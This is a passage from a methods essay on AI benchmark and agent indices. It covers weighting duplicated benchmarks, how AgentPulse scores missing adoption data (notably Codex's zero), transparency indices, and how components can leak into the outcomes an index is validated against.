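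One solution is to publish separate indices, as Epoch AI now does for software engineering and mathematics. A more ambitious solution is to estimate several capabilities for each model. A four-axis extension of the ECI separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests, and it predicts left-out scores much better than a single scale does. But only 6% of its table of scores is filled, and repeated fits produced different sets of axes until the method included extra assumptions. One assumption is that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last, which makes the index less suitable for testing whether a release improved. Current models also have no results on the older question-answering tests, so their positions on that axis come from the assumptions.

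### Duplicated and similar benchmarks

With equal weights, a benchmark included twice counts twice, so an index that includes every available score favours the skills measured by the most benchmarks. Statistical fits have the same weakness. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their method, even though the questions would be the same.

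*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes that similar benchmarks should share weight. The makers of an index choose a measure of distance between benchmarks, and a formula turns the distances into weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer want every benchmark to have some weight, near-identical benchmarks to have nearly equal weights, and small changes to a benchmark to change the weights only slightly. Adding a near-copy of a benchmark should also leave the weights of distant benchmarks almost unchanged.

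Berriaud and Wattenhofer require only that a copy of a benchmark affect just the weights of benchmarks near it. They don't impose the stronger requirement that a group of near-copies have exactly the weight of a single benchmark, because a tiny change in one test could then shift a lot of weight. Suppose one physics test gets half the weight and three very similar coding tests share the other half. If the coding tests are equally far apart, each should get a sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the third should get a quarter and the other two an eighth each. As all three become more alike, these two cases become almost indistinguishable, but their weights stay different.

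With this method, the makers of the index must choose the distance themselves, and the right choice is not obvious. Two coding tests, for example, may have similar descriptions but rank models quite differently.

### Weighting a patchy table

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested weight sharing on scores that developers had published. Their table has 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, with a coverage of 10.3%. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, much as the ECI does, and used a language model to measure how similar the benchmarks' descriptions were. Each benchmark's density is then

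ρ = sum of e^(−d² / 2h²) over all benchmarks, including itself

where d is the distance to each benchmark and h controls how close two benchmarks must be to count as similar. The benchmark's weight is proportional to 1/ρ. A benchmark with no close neighbours has a density of 1 and gets full weight. A benchmark with four exact copies has a density of 5, so it and its copies get a fifth each.

To test the method, Lin and Lin took eight benchmarks in turn, added four copies of each one's scores, and measured how far models moved in the ranking. The copies contain no new information, so ideally no model would move. With complete copies, models moved by an average of 5.91 places under simple averaging of standardised scores, 1.95 under the fitted curves with equal weights, and 0.63 with density weights, although in the worst case under density weights a model moved 44 places.

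The researchers then deleted the copied scores for some of the models that had a score on the original benchmark:

| Share of those models that also had the copies | Average movement, equal weights | Average movement, density weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

At 25% coverage, density weighting did slightly more harm than good. It gives the original benchmark and its four copies a fifth of the normal weight each, which is fine for a model tested on all five. But for a model tested only on the original, as most were at 25% coverage, the benchmark gets only a fifth of the weight it should have.

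This could easily happen with real benchmarks. Lin and Lin paired each of the 148 benchmarks with the one whose description was most similar. In 66 cases, no more than a quarter of the models with a score on one benchmark had a score on the other.

Lin and Lin solve this by calculating the density separately for each model, using only the benchmarks on which it has a score. The original benchmark then gets full weight if a model has no score on the copies, and a fifth of the weight if the model has scores on all five. At 25% coverage, this cut the average movement to 0.15 places. It also beat equal weighting in all 88 copying scenarios they tried. They developed this version after seeing the reversal, so a test on fresh data would be useful.

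Density weighting made the ranking more stable but not clearly more accurate. Lin and Lin hid some benchmarks and checked how well the overall ranking predicted models' order on them. Compared with equal weights, density weights changed the average rank correlation by −0.0016 among models with at least three scores from a core set of ten benchmarks, and by +0.0022 among models with at least one. On BIG-bench, an older collection of tasks with almost no missing scores, the change was +0.0038. None of these differences was statistically significant, nor was the difference between per-model weights and equal weights among models with at least three core scores.

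Adding the rest of the table's benchmarks to the core set raised the correlation from 0.804 to 0.839 in the first group and from 0.765 to 0.802 in the second, and both gains were significant. Equal weights produced similar gains. After Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks on which developers had used conflicting settings, the gain shrank to 0.024 and was no longer significant, so some of the improvement may depend on how comparable the scores are.

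Per-model density weights are therefore worth using when anyone can add benchmarks to an index, or when its makers collect whatever developers publish. They offer little to an index with a short, carefully chosen list of benchmarks. They also don't correct for selective reporting. Lin and Lin deleted scores from the BIG-bench table and found that both weighting methods did worse when the gaps depended strongly on the scores than when similar gaps were random.

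Running a few benchmarks on every model and predicting the other scores is a cheaper way to limit selective reporting than running every benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release. Given five scores for a model, their method predicted the rest with a median error of 4.8 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a mediocre one, but not to rank the top few. They tested the method only on published scores, so the error may be larger for results that developers withheld.

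## Scoring systems that expose few public signals

The makers of an index can fill in a missing benchmark score by running the benchmark, but they cannot count a product's users this way. If a company offers an agent only through its own website, outsiders have no download count or repository to examine. The agent's score then depends on the index's measurement scope, meaning where its makers look for signals.

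### Four reasons for a blank

A blank in the data can mean any of these:

| Reason for the blank | Example |
|---|---|
| The true value is zero | Installs of a VS Code extension that nobody has tried |
| The value exists but is private | The number of customers who pay for Devin |
| The signal can't apply to the product | Editor installs for a programming library |
| The value is public, but the index's makers didn't collect it | Downloads of a package missing from their list |

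Only the first reason justifies a score of zero, yet AgentPulse's adoption formula gives a zero in all four cases.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has a better system for recording missing information. It describes 30 prominent agents from public information, with 45 fields for each. The researchers entered "None" if they had confirmed that something didn't exist, "Not applicable" if the field was irrelevant to the agent, and "None found" if their search turned up nothing. "None found" still combines private information with information the researchers overlooked, which outsiders often can't tell apart, but it shows readers that the absence is unconfirmed.

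Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%). The share of safety fields left blank was 66% for agents that automate business workflows, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents, so an index that scored blanks as zero would partly be ranking types of product. Some developers may also have done safety work that the index would miss. Staufer and colleagues point out that Chinese developers may comply with standards without documenting it publicly.

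### AgentPulse's two rules for missing data

Gao and colleagues give agents without published benchmark scores a 0.5, which they call a neutral prior, and agents without observable adoption a zero, which they call "a measurement boundary rather than a quality judgment". But the formula adds up the zero like any other value, so an agent with no adoption data gets nothing for adoption, while one with no benchmark data still gets 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 toward its composite score.

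This difference decides some rankings. For example, it is the only reason OpenAI Codex (0.464) ranks below the OpenAI Agents SDK (0.577) and LangGraph (0.573). The two toolkits have no published benchmark scores, and Codex has no observed adoption. If both kinds of gap were scored as 0, the toolkits would fall to about 0.40, below Codex. If both were scored as 0.5, Codex would rise to 0.589, above both toolkits.

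The benchmark rule also means that an agent whose published scores average less than 50% would do better with no published scores at all.

Systems can also lose points, less visibly, for signals that can't apply to them. The 39 agents with no listing in the VS Code marketplace lose the quarter of the adoption factor that comes from installs. LangGraph is a programming library and has little use for an editor extension. If it has no installs, its adoption factor of 0.444 is out of a possible 0.75. Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.592, which would raise its composite from 0.573 to 0.610, above Claude Code's published 0.602.

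The zero is hardest to defend for ChatGPT, which Gao and colleagues say has no adoption footprint even though it is one of the most widely used AI products in the world. They add that people mention ChatGPT very often and that its ranking reflects this. But their sentiment formula averages the tone of the mentions, so more mentions don't by themselves raise the score.

Among the 11 agents with SWE-bench scores, Codex ranks 2nd on the benchmark (69.1%) but 4th on the composite, and Devin ranks 3rd (55.0%) but 9th. Gao and colleagues admit that both differences come from missing adoption data and call part of the disagreement between the two rankings "an artifact of measurement scope".

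The size of that part can be estimated from the rank correlation between the two orderings, which is 0.25. For 11 agents, this means the squared rank differences add up to about 165. Devin contributes 36 and Codex 4, together about a quarter of the total. Cline, which rises from 7th to 2nd with the help of 3.7 million installs, contributes 25.

### Five ways to score Codex

Claude Code, Cline and OpenHands are the three agents ranked above Codex in this group, with composites of 0.602, 0.585 and 0.530. Codex's place among the four depends on how the index treats its missing adoption data:

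| Treatment of Codex's adoption | Codex's composite | Place among the four |
|---|---|---|
| Score it as 0, as published | 0.464 | 4th |
| Use the other three agents' mean, 0.398 | 0.564 | 3rd |
| Use 0.5, as for missing benchmarks | 0.589 | 2nd |
| Leave it out and reweight Codex's other factors | 0.619 | 1st |
| Drop adoption for all four agents | 0.619 | 2nd |

Every treatment except the last makes an assumption about how popular Codex is. Using the mean assumes that it is about as popular as the agents whose adoption the index could measure. Using 0.5 assumes that it is at least as popular as four of the five other agents with published adoption factors, since only Cline (0.553) scores above 0.5.

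Reweighting divides Codex's total by the 0.75 of the weight that remains, which implicitly sets Codex's adoption to 0.619, its average on the other three factors. That is higher than Cline's adoption factor, the highest of any coding agent in the index. Reweighting also rewards developers for hiding a weak component. If Anthropic could conceal all of Claude Code's adoption data, reweighting would raise Claude Code's composite from 0.602 to 0.680.

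Removing adoption from all four agents' scores treats them equally. Claude Code then scores 0.680, Codex 0.619, OpenHands 0.616 and Cline 0.596. However, Cline falls from second to last because its installs no longer count, and the gap between Codex and OpenHands is too small to mean much.

If we assume nothing about Codex's adoption, its composite could be anywhere from 0.464 to 0.714. It would pass OpenHands with an adoption factor above 0.264, Cline with one above 0.484 and Claude Code with one above 0.552, so it could rank anywhere from first to fourth. Predicting its adoption from its benchmark scores wouldn't narrow the range much, because the two factors are almost uncorrelated across the 50 agents.

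### Codex's public signals in April 2026

Gao and colleagues treat Codex as a closed API (a service that other programs call over the internet). But OpenAI's pages show that Codex had a public repository, a package and an editor extension before the paper came out in April 2026.

OpenAI released Codex CLI, a terminal version of Codex, as open-source software on 16 April 2025, as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*. By mid-April 2026, its GitHub repository contained 5,523 commits and included instructions for installing the package from npm, one of the two registries that AgentPulse counts. *Introducing the Codex IDE extension*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, announced a VS Code extension built on the same open-source code. A reply by vb (2025) is dated 30 August 2025, so the extension was at least seven months old when AgentPulse appeared.

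The zero therefore came from the index's signal mapping, which lists where its software looks for each agent's repository, packages and marketplace listing. Gao and colleagues' registry puts Codex in the category of "IDE-integrated coding assistants", which are built into a code editor. That description fits the extension better than the cloud version of Codex, which runs on remote servers, although Gao and colleagues may have meant only the cloud version.

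Codex's ecosystem factor is another sign of a mapping problem. Subtracting the other factors from Codex's composite gives an ecosystem factor of about 0.35, but an agent without a repository or an extension can score at most 0.30, for a very recent update. Either the software had some of Codex's repository or marketplace data, or it filled a gap with a default that the paper doesn't mention. Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar problem, since the paper lists it both among the agents in the VS Code marketplace and among those with no marketplace listing.

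Public figures from early 2026 show roughly what the zero cost Codex. oosmetrics' *openai/codex* (2026) recorded 63,798 GitHub stars on 8 March. Under AgentPulse's formula, stars alone give an adoption factor of

0.40 × log₁₀(63,799) / 5.5 = 0.35

This would raise Codex's composite to 0.551, which is third among the four. Socket, a company that monitors software packages, reported 1,372,894 weekly downloads from npm. These add

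0.35 × log₁₀(1,372,895) / 7 = 0.31

Codex's adoption factor becomes 0.66 and its composite 0.628, which puts it first, ahead of Claude Code at 0.602. Counting VS Code installs would raise its composite further.

Even if automated builds accounted for 99% of these downloads, Codex would still be narrowly ahead, with 0.603. The paper doesn't say what period its own download counts cover. A period longer than a week would only help Codex.

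Open-source status is also a poor guide to what an index can observe. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of their 30 agents had an open-source harness, the software that surrounds the model. The seven include Codex but not Claude Code, yet in AgentPulse Claude Code has an adoption factor of 0.368 and Codex has zero. Devin also has zero, which may reflect private data. Gao and colleagues describe its distribution as closed, but they describe Codex's the same way, so the description needs checking.

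### Remedies and their costs

Index makers should first check whether a missing value is really missing, because even careful researchers overlook public information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information. For six of the companies, both the researchers and an AI agent searched public sources. On average, for 13 of the 100 items, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed, and for 8 it missed information that they had found. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so experts had to check its findings.

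Sending draft scores to developers also helps. The companies in the transparency index clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 items, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points. Some of that increase came from new disclosures rather than corrections of the researchers' mistakes. The main drawback is time, since the whole project took a year.

For values that remain unknown, the makers can publish bounds. Mushkani, in *Measuring What Matters*, does this for the AI Pluralism Index, which scores AI developers on how far the people affected by their systems can influence them. The index calculates each score in three ways: with unknown items counted as 0, with unknown items left out, and with unknown items counted as 1. If K is the average of the known items and c is the coverage, meaning the share of items that are known, the three scores are

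cK, K and cK + (1 − c)

The gap between the lowest and highest possible scores is therefore 1 − c. In the pilot results, OpenAI scored 0.32 on its known items with about 40% coverage, and Anthropic scored 0.20 with about 28%. If coverage is similar across the index's four parts, OpenAI's bounds are roughly 0.13 and 0.73, and Anthropic's are 0.06 and 0.78. OpenAI's whole range lies inside Anthropic's, so the bounds don't determine which company should rank higher.

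Assuming that a hidden value is no higher than the highest observed one can make the bounds too narrow. For Codex, capping adoption at Cline's 0.553 gives a maximum composite of 0.602, but Codex scores 0.628 when its stars and downloads are included. The most popular products may be those whose makers don't need public package registries.

Separate tables for open and closed systems avoid comparing measured adoption with unmeasured adoption, but they don't help a buyer choose between an open agent and a closed one. Many products are also hard to classify. Codex, for example, has an open-source terminal program, a desktop app and a cloud service. It would be better to divide the tables by signal. One could rank every agent on the signals available for all of them, and a second could add adoption for the agents where it is known. Gao and colleagues similarly recommend reading any AgentPulse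 ranking that includes closed agents alongside a ranking by benchmarks alone.

A coverage figure beside each score is easy to produce and should be standard. The simplest version is the share of an agent's total weight that rests on observed data. For Codex as published, this would be at most 75%. Signals that can't apply should be left out of the calculation, or a library will appear to have missing data on editor installs. A coverage figure leaves the ranking unchanged, though, and many readers will look only at the ranking. It also can't reveal a mapping error if the software records a wrong zero as an observed value.

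A stricter version is minimum coverage, where the index ranks a system only when enough of its data are known. Mushkani recommends minimum levels of coverage when organisations use the index to choose suppliers. It is difficult to set a minimum that leaves enough systems for a useful ranking. Coverage in the pilot ran from about 15% to 40%, so a 50% minimum would have excluded every developer. If AgentPulse required at least one adoption signal, it would exclude ChatGPT, which would limit its value as a ranking of AI agents by real-world use.

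The last option is to ask developers for their private data, but most don't answer. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded at all, and the researchers received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports for the transparency index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

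The figures that developers supply are hard to compare. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly active users in June, about 20% of them knowledge workers rather than developers, whereas Cline's 3.7 million is a count of installs. The makers of a coding-tool index would also have to decide whether to count someone who uses Codex to make spreadsheets. Outsiders can't verify the 5 million, and a company with falling usage has little reason to publish a figure. Index makers who ask for private data should ask every developer the same question, such as how many people used the product for coding in a given week, and label the answers as self-reported.

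The most sensible combination for an index like AgentPulse is to check the mappings, rank all agents on the signals they share, and show adoption separately with a coverage figure. Some agents would then have no single score, but the Codex example shows that such a score may mostly reflect how the index handles missing data.

### When zero is the right score

Some indices measure disclosure itself, so a missing value counts as data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives one point for each of its 100 items that a company discloses adequately. One item is the amount of energy used in a model's final training run. A company that doesn't publish this figure should get zero for the item, because the index measures whether the company disclosed its energy use, not how much it used. Filling in the average or reweighting the other items would defeat the purpose of the index.

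The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. The scores reflect how much the companies disclose, so a company could earn a point for reporting its energy use even if that use was very high. They also differ from the kind of openness relevant to AgentPulse. Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download their models but scored 26 and 32, because releasing a model's weights is only one of the 100 items.

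Even this index sometimes awards a point when a company doesn't disclose a number. A company that trains its models on a rented cloud service may not know how much energy the training used. Wan and colleagues award the point if the company says it lacks the information and names the supplier that has it. They usually also award it if a contract forbids disclosure and the company says so clearly. The rule is fair to companies that can't get the data, but it lets a company earn the point for energy use without the public learning the figure.

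The case for scoring missing evidence as zero is weaker in the AI Pluralism Index, because a company could consult the people affected by its products without publishing any record of it. Mushkani still recommends the lowest of the three scores for purchasing and for safety-critical uses. That sensibly puts the burden of proof on the supplier, which can publish the evidence if it wants the contract. For research comparisons, Mushkani recommends the score based on known items, published with the full range.

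The choice of rule also affects whether companies have a reason to admit what they don't do. In the AI Pluralism Index, a confirmed "no" on a yes-or-no item counts as 0, while an unknown item is left out of the known-items score. A company can therefore lower that score by admitting, for example, that it lacks a complaints process. The index's lowest score counts both admission and silence as 0. The transparency index can reward admission. In its 2024 edition, several companies disclosed for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data.

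Giving zero for missing evidence also encourages companies to publish documents that don't reflect what they do. Mushkani acknowledges this risk and tries to limit it by requiring dated documents and giving more credit for independent audits with published findings than for companies' own statements.

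## Keeping components out of the outcome the index is tested against

People who build an index usually justify it by testing it against an outcome, a quantity outside the index that a good ranking should predict. For example, if an index of coding tools is meant to show which ones developers rely on, its high scorers should have more paying users next year than its low scorers. The test is informative only if a bad index could fail it. If information about the outcome has leaked into the index, the two will agree however poor the index is.

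### What a test against an outcome shows

Psychologists call the outcome a criterion and have argued about how to choose one since at least the 1940s. A textbook chapter, *Criterion validity*, repeats an old example about throwing horseshoes. If accuracy correlated highly with success in college, it would be a valid predictor of that success, although nobody would call it a measure of academic ability. Similarly, an index that passes the test predicts the outcome but may not measure what its name suggests.

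The outcome must also be a good measure of what the index is meant to predict. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) discusses the US military's practice of checking its enlistment test against recruits' training grades. Those grades came largely from written exams, which may depend on verbal ability more than the job does. This is criterion contamination, meaning that something irrelevant affects the outcome. The exams also left out practical skills such as handling equipment, which is criterion deficiency. Contamination does the most harm when the irrelevant factor also affects the predictor. An enlistment test that favors good readers will predict grades from exams that also favor them, even if reading hardly matters on the job. A capability index made of multiple-choice benchmarks would have the same unfair advantage if its makers tested it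 against another multiple-choice exam.

A fairly low correlation can still be useful. In an invented example from the National Research Council, test scores and job performance correlate at 0.40, and 98% of high scorers do the job at least adequately, compared with 53% of low scorers. Errors in measuring the outcome lower the correlation. Including index components in the outcome usually raises it, so a high correlation needs more checking than a modest one.

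### The part-whole effect

The simplest leak is an outcome that is already in the index. Take an index that is the plain average of k components, and suppose the components are unrelated and have the same variance, σ²:

C = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_k) / k

The covariance of x_1 with C is σ²/k, because x_1 is related only to its own share of the average. The variance of the sum is kσ², and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so the variance of C is also σ²/k. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

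(σ²/k) / (σ × σ/√k) = 1/√k

If four components are uncorrelated with one another, each still correlates with the index at 0.5, only because it is part of the index. Spearman's correlation is slightly lower, at about 0.48 for normally distributed data. A significance test does not guard against this, because the correlation is real. In a sample of 50 systems, a correlation of 0.5 would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, so it would look like strong evidence.

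For a group of m components out of k, the correlation with the total is √(m/k). Evans (2021), in *Subscale/total correlations*, checked this by simulating 5,000 people's random answers to 12 unrelated questions, divided into three groups of four. The formula gives 0.58 for each group, and the simulated correlations were 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59.

Testing one index against another can cause the same problem if they share components. If one index averages k unrelated components, the other averages l, and they have m in common, they correlate at m / √(kl). Two indices with four components each would correlate at 0.5 if they shared two.

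With unequal weights, still assuming unrelated components, component i correlates with the index at

w_i σ_i / √(w_1²σ_1² + w_2²σ_2² + …)

If the components are related, the general version follows from the variance formula that Paruolo and colleagues use:

(Σw)_i / (σ_i √(w′Σw))

Σ is again the covariance matrix, and (Σw)_i is component i's covariance with the whole index.

Test designers correct for the effect by correlating each question with the total of the other questions. Someone who has only the published figures can often do this by arithmetic. If a component correlates with the index at r, the index has standard deviation S, and the component multiplied by its weight has standard deviation s, the corrected correlation is

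(rS − s) / √(S² + s² − 2rSs)

For four unrelated components with equal weights, r is 0.5 and S is twice s, so the result is 0, as it should be.

The correction makes a large difference to AgentPulse's factors. These figures use the published correlations between factors and assume that all four have equal spread:

| Factor | Correlation with the index if factors were unrelated | Using the published correlations | With the other three factors only |
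|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Adoption | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Sentiment | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Ecosystem health | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sentiment correlates with the index at 0.41 almost entirely because it is part of the index. Ecosystem health keeps most of its correlation when it is left out of the index, because it is related to benchmarks and adoption.

The guide to Lertap, a program for analysing tests, says the inflation may be noticeable in tests with about 30 questions or fewer. Most AI indices have far fewer components than that. Evans points out that researchers usually correct the figures for single questions but not for groups of questions, and sees no good reason for the difference. Most of AgentPulse's factors are groups of signals, so index makers who followed this custom would not correct them.

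### Five routes for a leak

An index and the outcome it is tested against can share a variable even if no one deliberately included it in both. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) studied 75 search systems entered in TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. An AI tool called Umbrela had rated the relevance of the retrieved passages, and the system ranking based on its ratings was close to the one based on human assessments. They then simulated what would happen if every system used Umbrela's ratings to reorder its own results.

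Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between the AI and human rankings of the top 60 systems, τ fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it fell to −0.40, so the two rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. That figure is rough because it covers only five systems and people had judged only 27 of the queries. The inflated scores are more convincing evidence, since twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela as the judge but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judges. Reordering also improved the systems' results according to the human judges, so Umbrela was a good component, but once the systems used it, it was no longer a good outcome to test them against.

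An index and the outcome it is tested against can also share a source, even when they measure different things. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) warns that the AI model used to judge search systems is often also part of those systems. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared how well 15 models answer questions with how well they judge other models' answers. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 on one set of questions and 0.84 on another. But both rankings relied on GPT-4o, which rated the answers and determined which judgements counted as correct, so a model with preferences like GPT-4o's could do well on both. Their better evidence comes from human votes on Chatbot Arena. They combined their benchmark with IFEval, which doesn't use an AI judge, and the result correlated at 0.94 with Arena's ranking of 23 models.

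A shared source can be hard to spot. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examined a benchmark in six languages whose reference answers were meant to combine those of two annotators. The software broke ties by position by default, so the reference answers matched the first annotator's more often than the second's in every language, by 2.7 to 12.9 percentage points. Any system that followed the first annotator's habits got a higher score, though neither annotator was more correct.

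Third, the index and the outcome can have a common cause, such as popularity. A widely used tool gets more stars, more posts and more questions from confused users. If popularity correlates with an index at 0.7 and with an outcome at 0.7, and nothing else connects them, the index and the outcome will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This is a leak if the makers offer the 0.49 as evidence that the index measures quality, but it is harmless if the index is supposed to measure popularity.

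Reputation can work in the same way. *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation* (Lefkowitz and Battista, 1995) found that supervisors' liking for their subordinates was strongly associated with the performance ratings they gave, independently of the subordinates' ability. If an AI index includes sentiment and its makers test it against a satisfaction survey, a well-liked company may do well on both for reasons unrelated to its product. Arena's blind voting reduces this risk, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, but an attractive writing style could still affect both the index and the outcome it is tested against.

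The fourth route is through gaps in the data. *Validity, Reliability, and Significance* (Riezler and Hagmann, 2021), a textbook on machine-learning methods, describes a breast-cancer dataset in which patients' ID numbers helped predict who had cancer, apparently because the organisers had combined data from several institutions and the positive cases came from particular ones. Removing the diagnosis fields from another medical dataset left traces that revealed the diagnosis.

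A missing repository can also reveal an AI product's outcome. Suppose 15 of 50 agents have no public repository, as in AgentPulse, and get zero on both the index and the outcome, while the index and the outcome are unrelated among the other 35. The 15 agents tie for last in both rankings, and this alone produces a rank correlation of about 0.65 across all 50. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by testing AgentPulse on only the 35 agents with repositories.

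Missing results can also affect the outcome in less obvious ways. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tested two ways of scoring agents against each model's average result from the available outside sources. The paper acknowledges that it didn't adjust for which sources covered which models. Without that adjustment, the average favours models with results only from easy tests, and an index missing the same results could share the bias.

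The last route is feedback, where the published ranking changes the outcome. If buyers choose a coding tool because it ranks first, next year's usage figures will agree with the index even if the ranking was arbitrary. How often this happens is unknown. The experiment mentioned earlier, which changed GitHub projects' star counts, found no effect on downloads. That is some evidence against a strong effect, though a ranking used in company purchasing might have more influence.

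Developers' responses to an index can instead make it worse at predicting quality. Clarke and Dietz expect agreement between AI and human judges to decline as developers build the AI judges into their systems. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes a similar conclusion by Singh and colleagues, that unequal access to Arena's data leads to models that suit Arena better than they suit users in general. An index could therefore become worse at predicting quality even as it predicts sales more accurately.

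### Hagmann and Riezler's circularity test

Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, developed a statistical test for the first route. They were concerned about medical studies that train a model to predict a disease from the same measurements that define the disease. Their test looks for inputs that determine the outcome exactly:

1. Fit a generalised additive model to each combination of inputs. This kind of model adds up a separate curve for each input, or sometimes for a pair of inputs, and each curve can take whatever shape fits the data best.

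2. Calculate how much of the variation in the outcome each model explains, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Among the models that come close to 100%, pick the one with the fewest adjustable parameters.

3. Fit a model with all the inputs and examine the curves for those outside the chosen combination. If these curves are flat at zero, the other inputs add nothing, and the chosen inputs are circular.

One example is a dataset of 318,375 patent pairs for training patent search engines. Each pair had a relevance score from 0 to 3, which depended entirely on whether the patents belonged to the same family and who had cited one in connection with the other. The three inputs that recorded family membership and citations explained 100% of the variation in the score. Two measures of text similarity explained 62% on their own, but their curves were flat when the model also included the other three inputs.

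The researchers also trained a neural network on all five inputs to predict a simpler target, whether a patent was relevant or irrelevant. It scored 100% on new patents, but when they set the family and citation inputs to zero, its score fell to 0%. Testing on new patents could not expose the problem because the same rule had labeled both the old and new patents. For the same reason, testing an index on a new list of AI systems doesn't remove a leak in its formula.

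To apply the method to an index, its makers would treat the signals as inputs. If GitHub stars were both a signal and the outcome, that signal alone would explain 100% of the outcome, and every other signal's curve would be flat.

The test misses most of the other routes because it detects only nearly exact rules. In the popularity example, the index and the outcome correlate at 0.49, so the index explains only 24% of the variation in the outcome. Two variables from one source may be just as loosely related. Shared gaps determine the outcome only for the systems that have them. Feedback may start only after the makers collect the signals.

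Hagmann and Riezler say that a correlation cut-off can't separate circular inputs from inputs that are merely strongly related to the outcome. When they made the leak only partial, by including just one kind of citation among the inputs, the network scored 83% and text similarity still contributed strongly, so the test would not have given a clear positive.

Small samples cause the opposite problem. AgentPulse has only 50 agents but 18 signals, which can be combined in 262,143 ways. With flexible curves, some of those combinations would probably fit the 50 points almost perfectly by chance. For most index makers, reading how the outcome is defined is quicker and safer. The test is more useful when the outcome is another organisation's score with a secret formula and there are thousands of systems to compare.

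### A procedure for removing leaks

1. Name the outcome before building the index, and state what result would count as success. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models predict the effects of changes in companies, is a recent example. Before running the benchmark, the researchers decided that its ranking of 12 models should correlate at 0.6 or more with a ranking based on real changes. The result was 0.92, with a 95% interval that went down to 0.50. They also labelled the checks they had added later. Not everything was fixed in advance, since they settled the final set of 33 real changes after seeing the benchmark results, but readers can see this because they published the dates.

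2. Trace every signal to its source, including the values used to fill gaps. AgentPulse's star counts, contributor counts and issue records, for example, all come from GitHub. The list of systems needs tracing too. Gao and colleagues find new agents partly by scanning OpenRouter's catalogue and GitHub's trending projects, so an outcome from either site is linked to which agents are in the index. Leaving out unpopular agents narrows the range of the outcome, which tends to lower the correlation.

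3. Remove every component that shares a source with the outcome. If only one signal in a component does, the makers can remove that signal and keep the others. They should also leave out systems with no observed outcome instead of giving them a zero.

4. Recompute the remaining weights by dividing each by their total. When Gao and colleagues tested AgentPulse against GitHub stars, they removed adoption and ecosystem health. This left benchmarks with 0.35 / 0.55 = 64% of the weight and sentiment with 36%. Choosing new weights that improve the result would introduce another leak.

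5. Fix the index at one date and measure the outcome later. The outcome should be something new, such as users gained in the following six months. If a project goes from 50,000 stars to 52,000, 96% of the later total already existed when the makers fixed the index.

6. Compare the index with a simple baseline, such as the age of each system or its current popularity.

The fifth step matters because agreement on the same day may not carry over to the next. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026) compared five methods of scoring the sentiment of financial text. With the usual samples and detailed scores, the methods that agreed best with human readers were also most strongly associated with share-price movements on the same day. The association with the next day's movements was weaker, and the best method depended on how the researchers recorded the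 scores. Five methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but an index that matches today's usage clearly needs a separate test before anyone treats it as a forecast.

Measuring the outcome later than the index doesn't rule out feedback, because a published ranking takes time to affect the outcome. To avoid feedback, the index's makers can keep the ranking private until they have measured the outcome, or calculate the index from data collected before it was first published.

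The baseline in the sixth step deals with common causes. Suppose an index correlates with later usage at 0.6, which sounds impressive. Current popularity correlates with later usage at 0.8 and with the index at 0.7. The partial correlation, which measures how closely the index and later usage are related once popularity is taken into account, is

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.09

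Popularity alone explains 64% of the variation in later usage, and adding the index raises this to only 64.3%, so a buyer who wanted to predict usage could ignore the index. The popularity baseline can use the same data source as the outcome because it is meant to show how much anyone could have predicted without the index.

### The reduced index and the published one

The main drawback of removing components is that the test no longer applies to the published index. AgentPulse's reduced version leaves out 45% of the original weight. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not show whether the full composite predicts anything further.

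Given the published correlations and assuming equal spread, AgentPulse's reduced and full versions would correlate at about 0.78. Even a correlation this high only loosely limits how well the full version would predict an outcome. If the reduced version correlated with some outcome at 0.6, the full version's correlation with it could be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.97. The makers can't narrow this range by testing the full version against the same outcome, because that would bring back the leak they removed.

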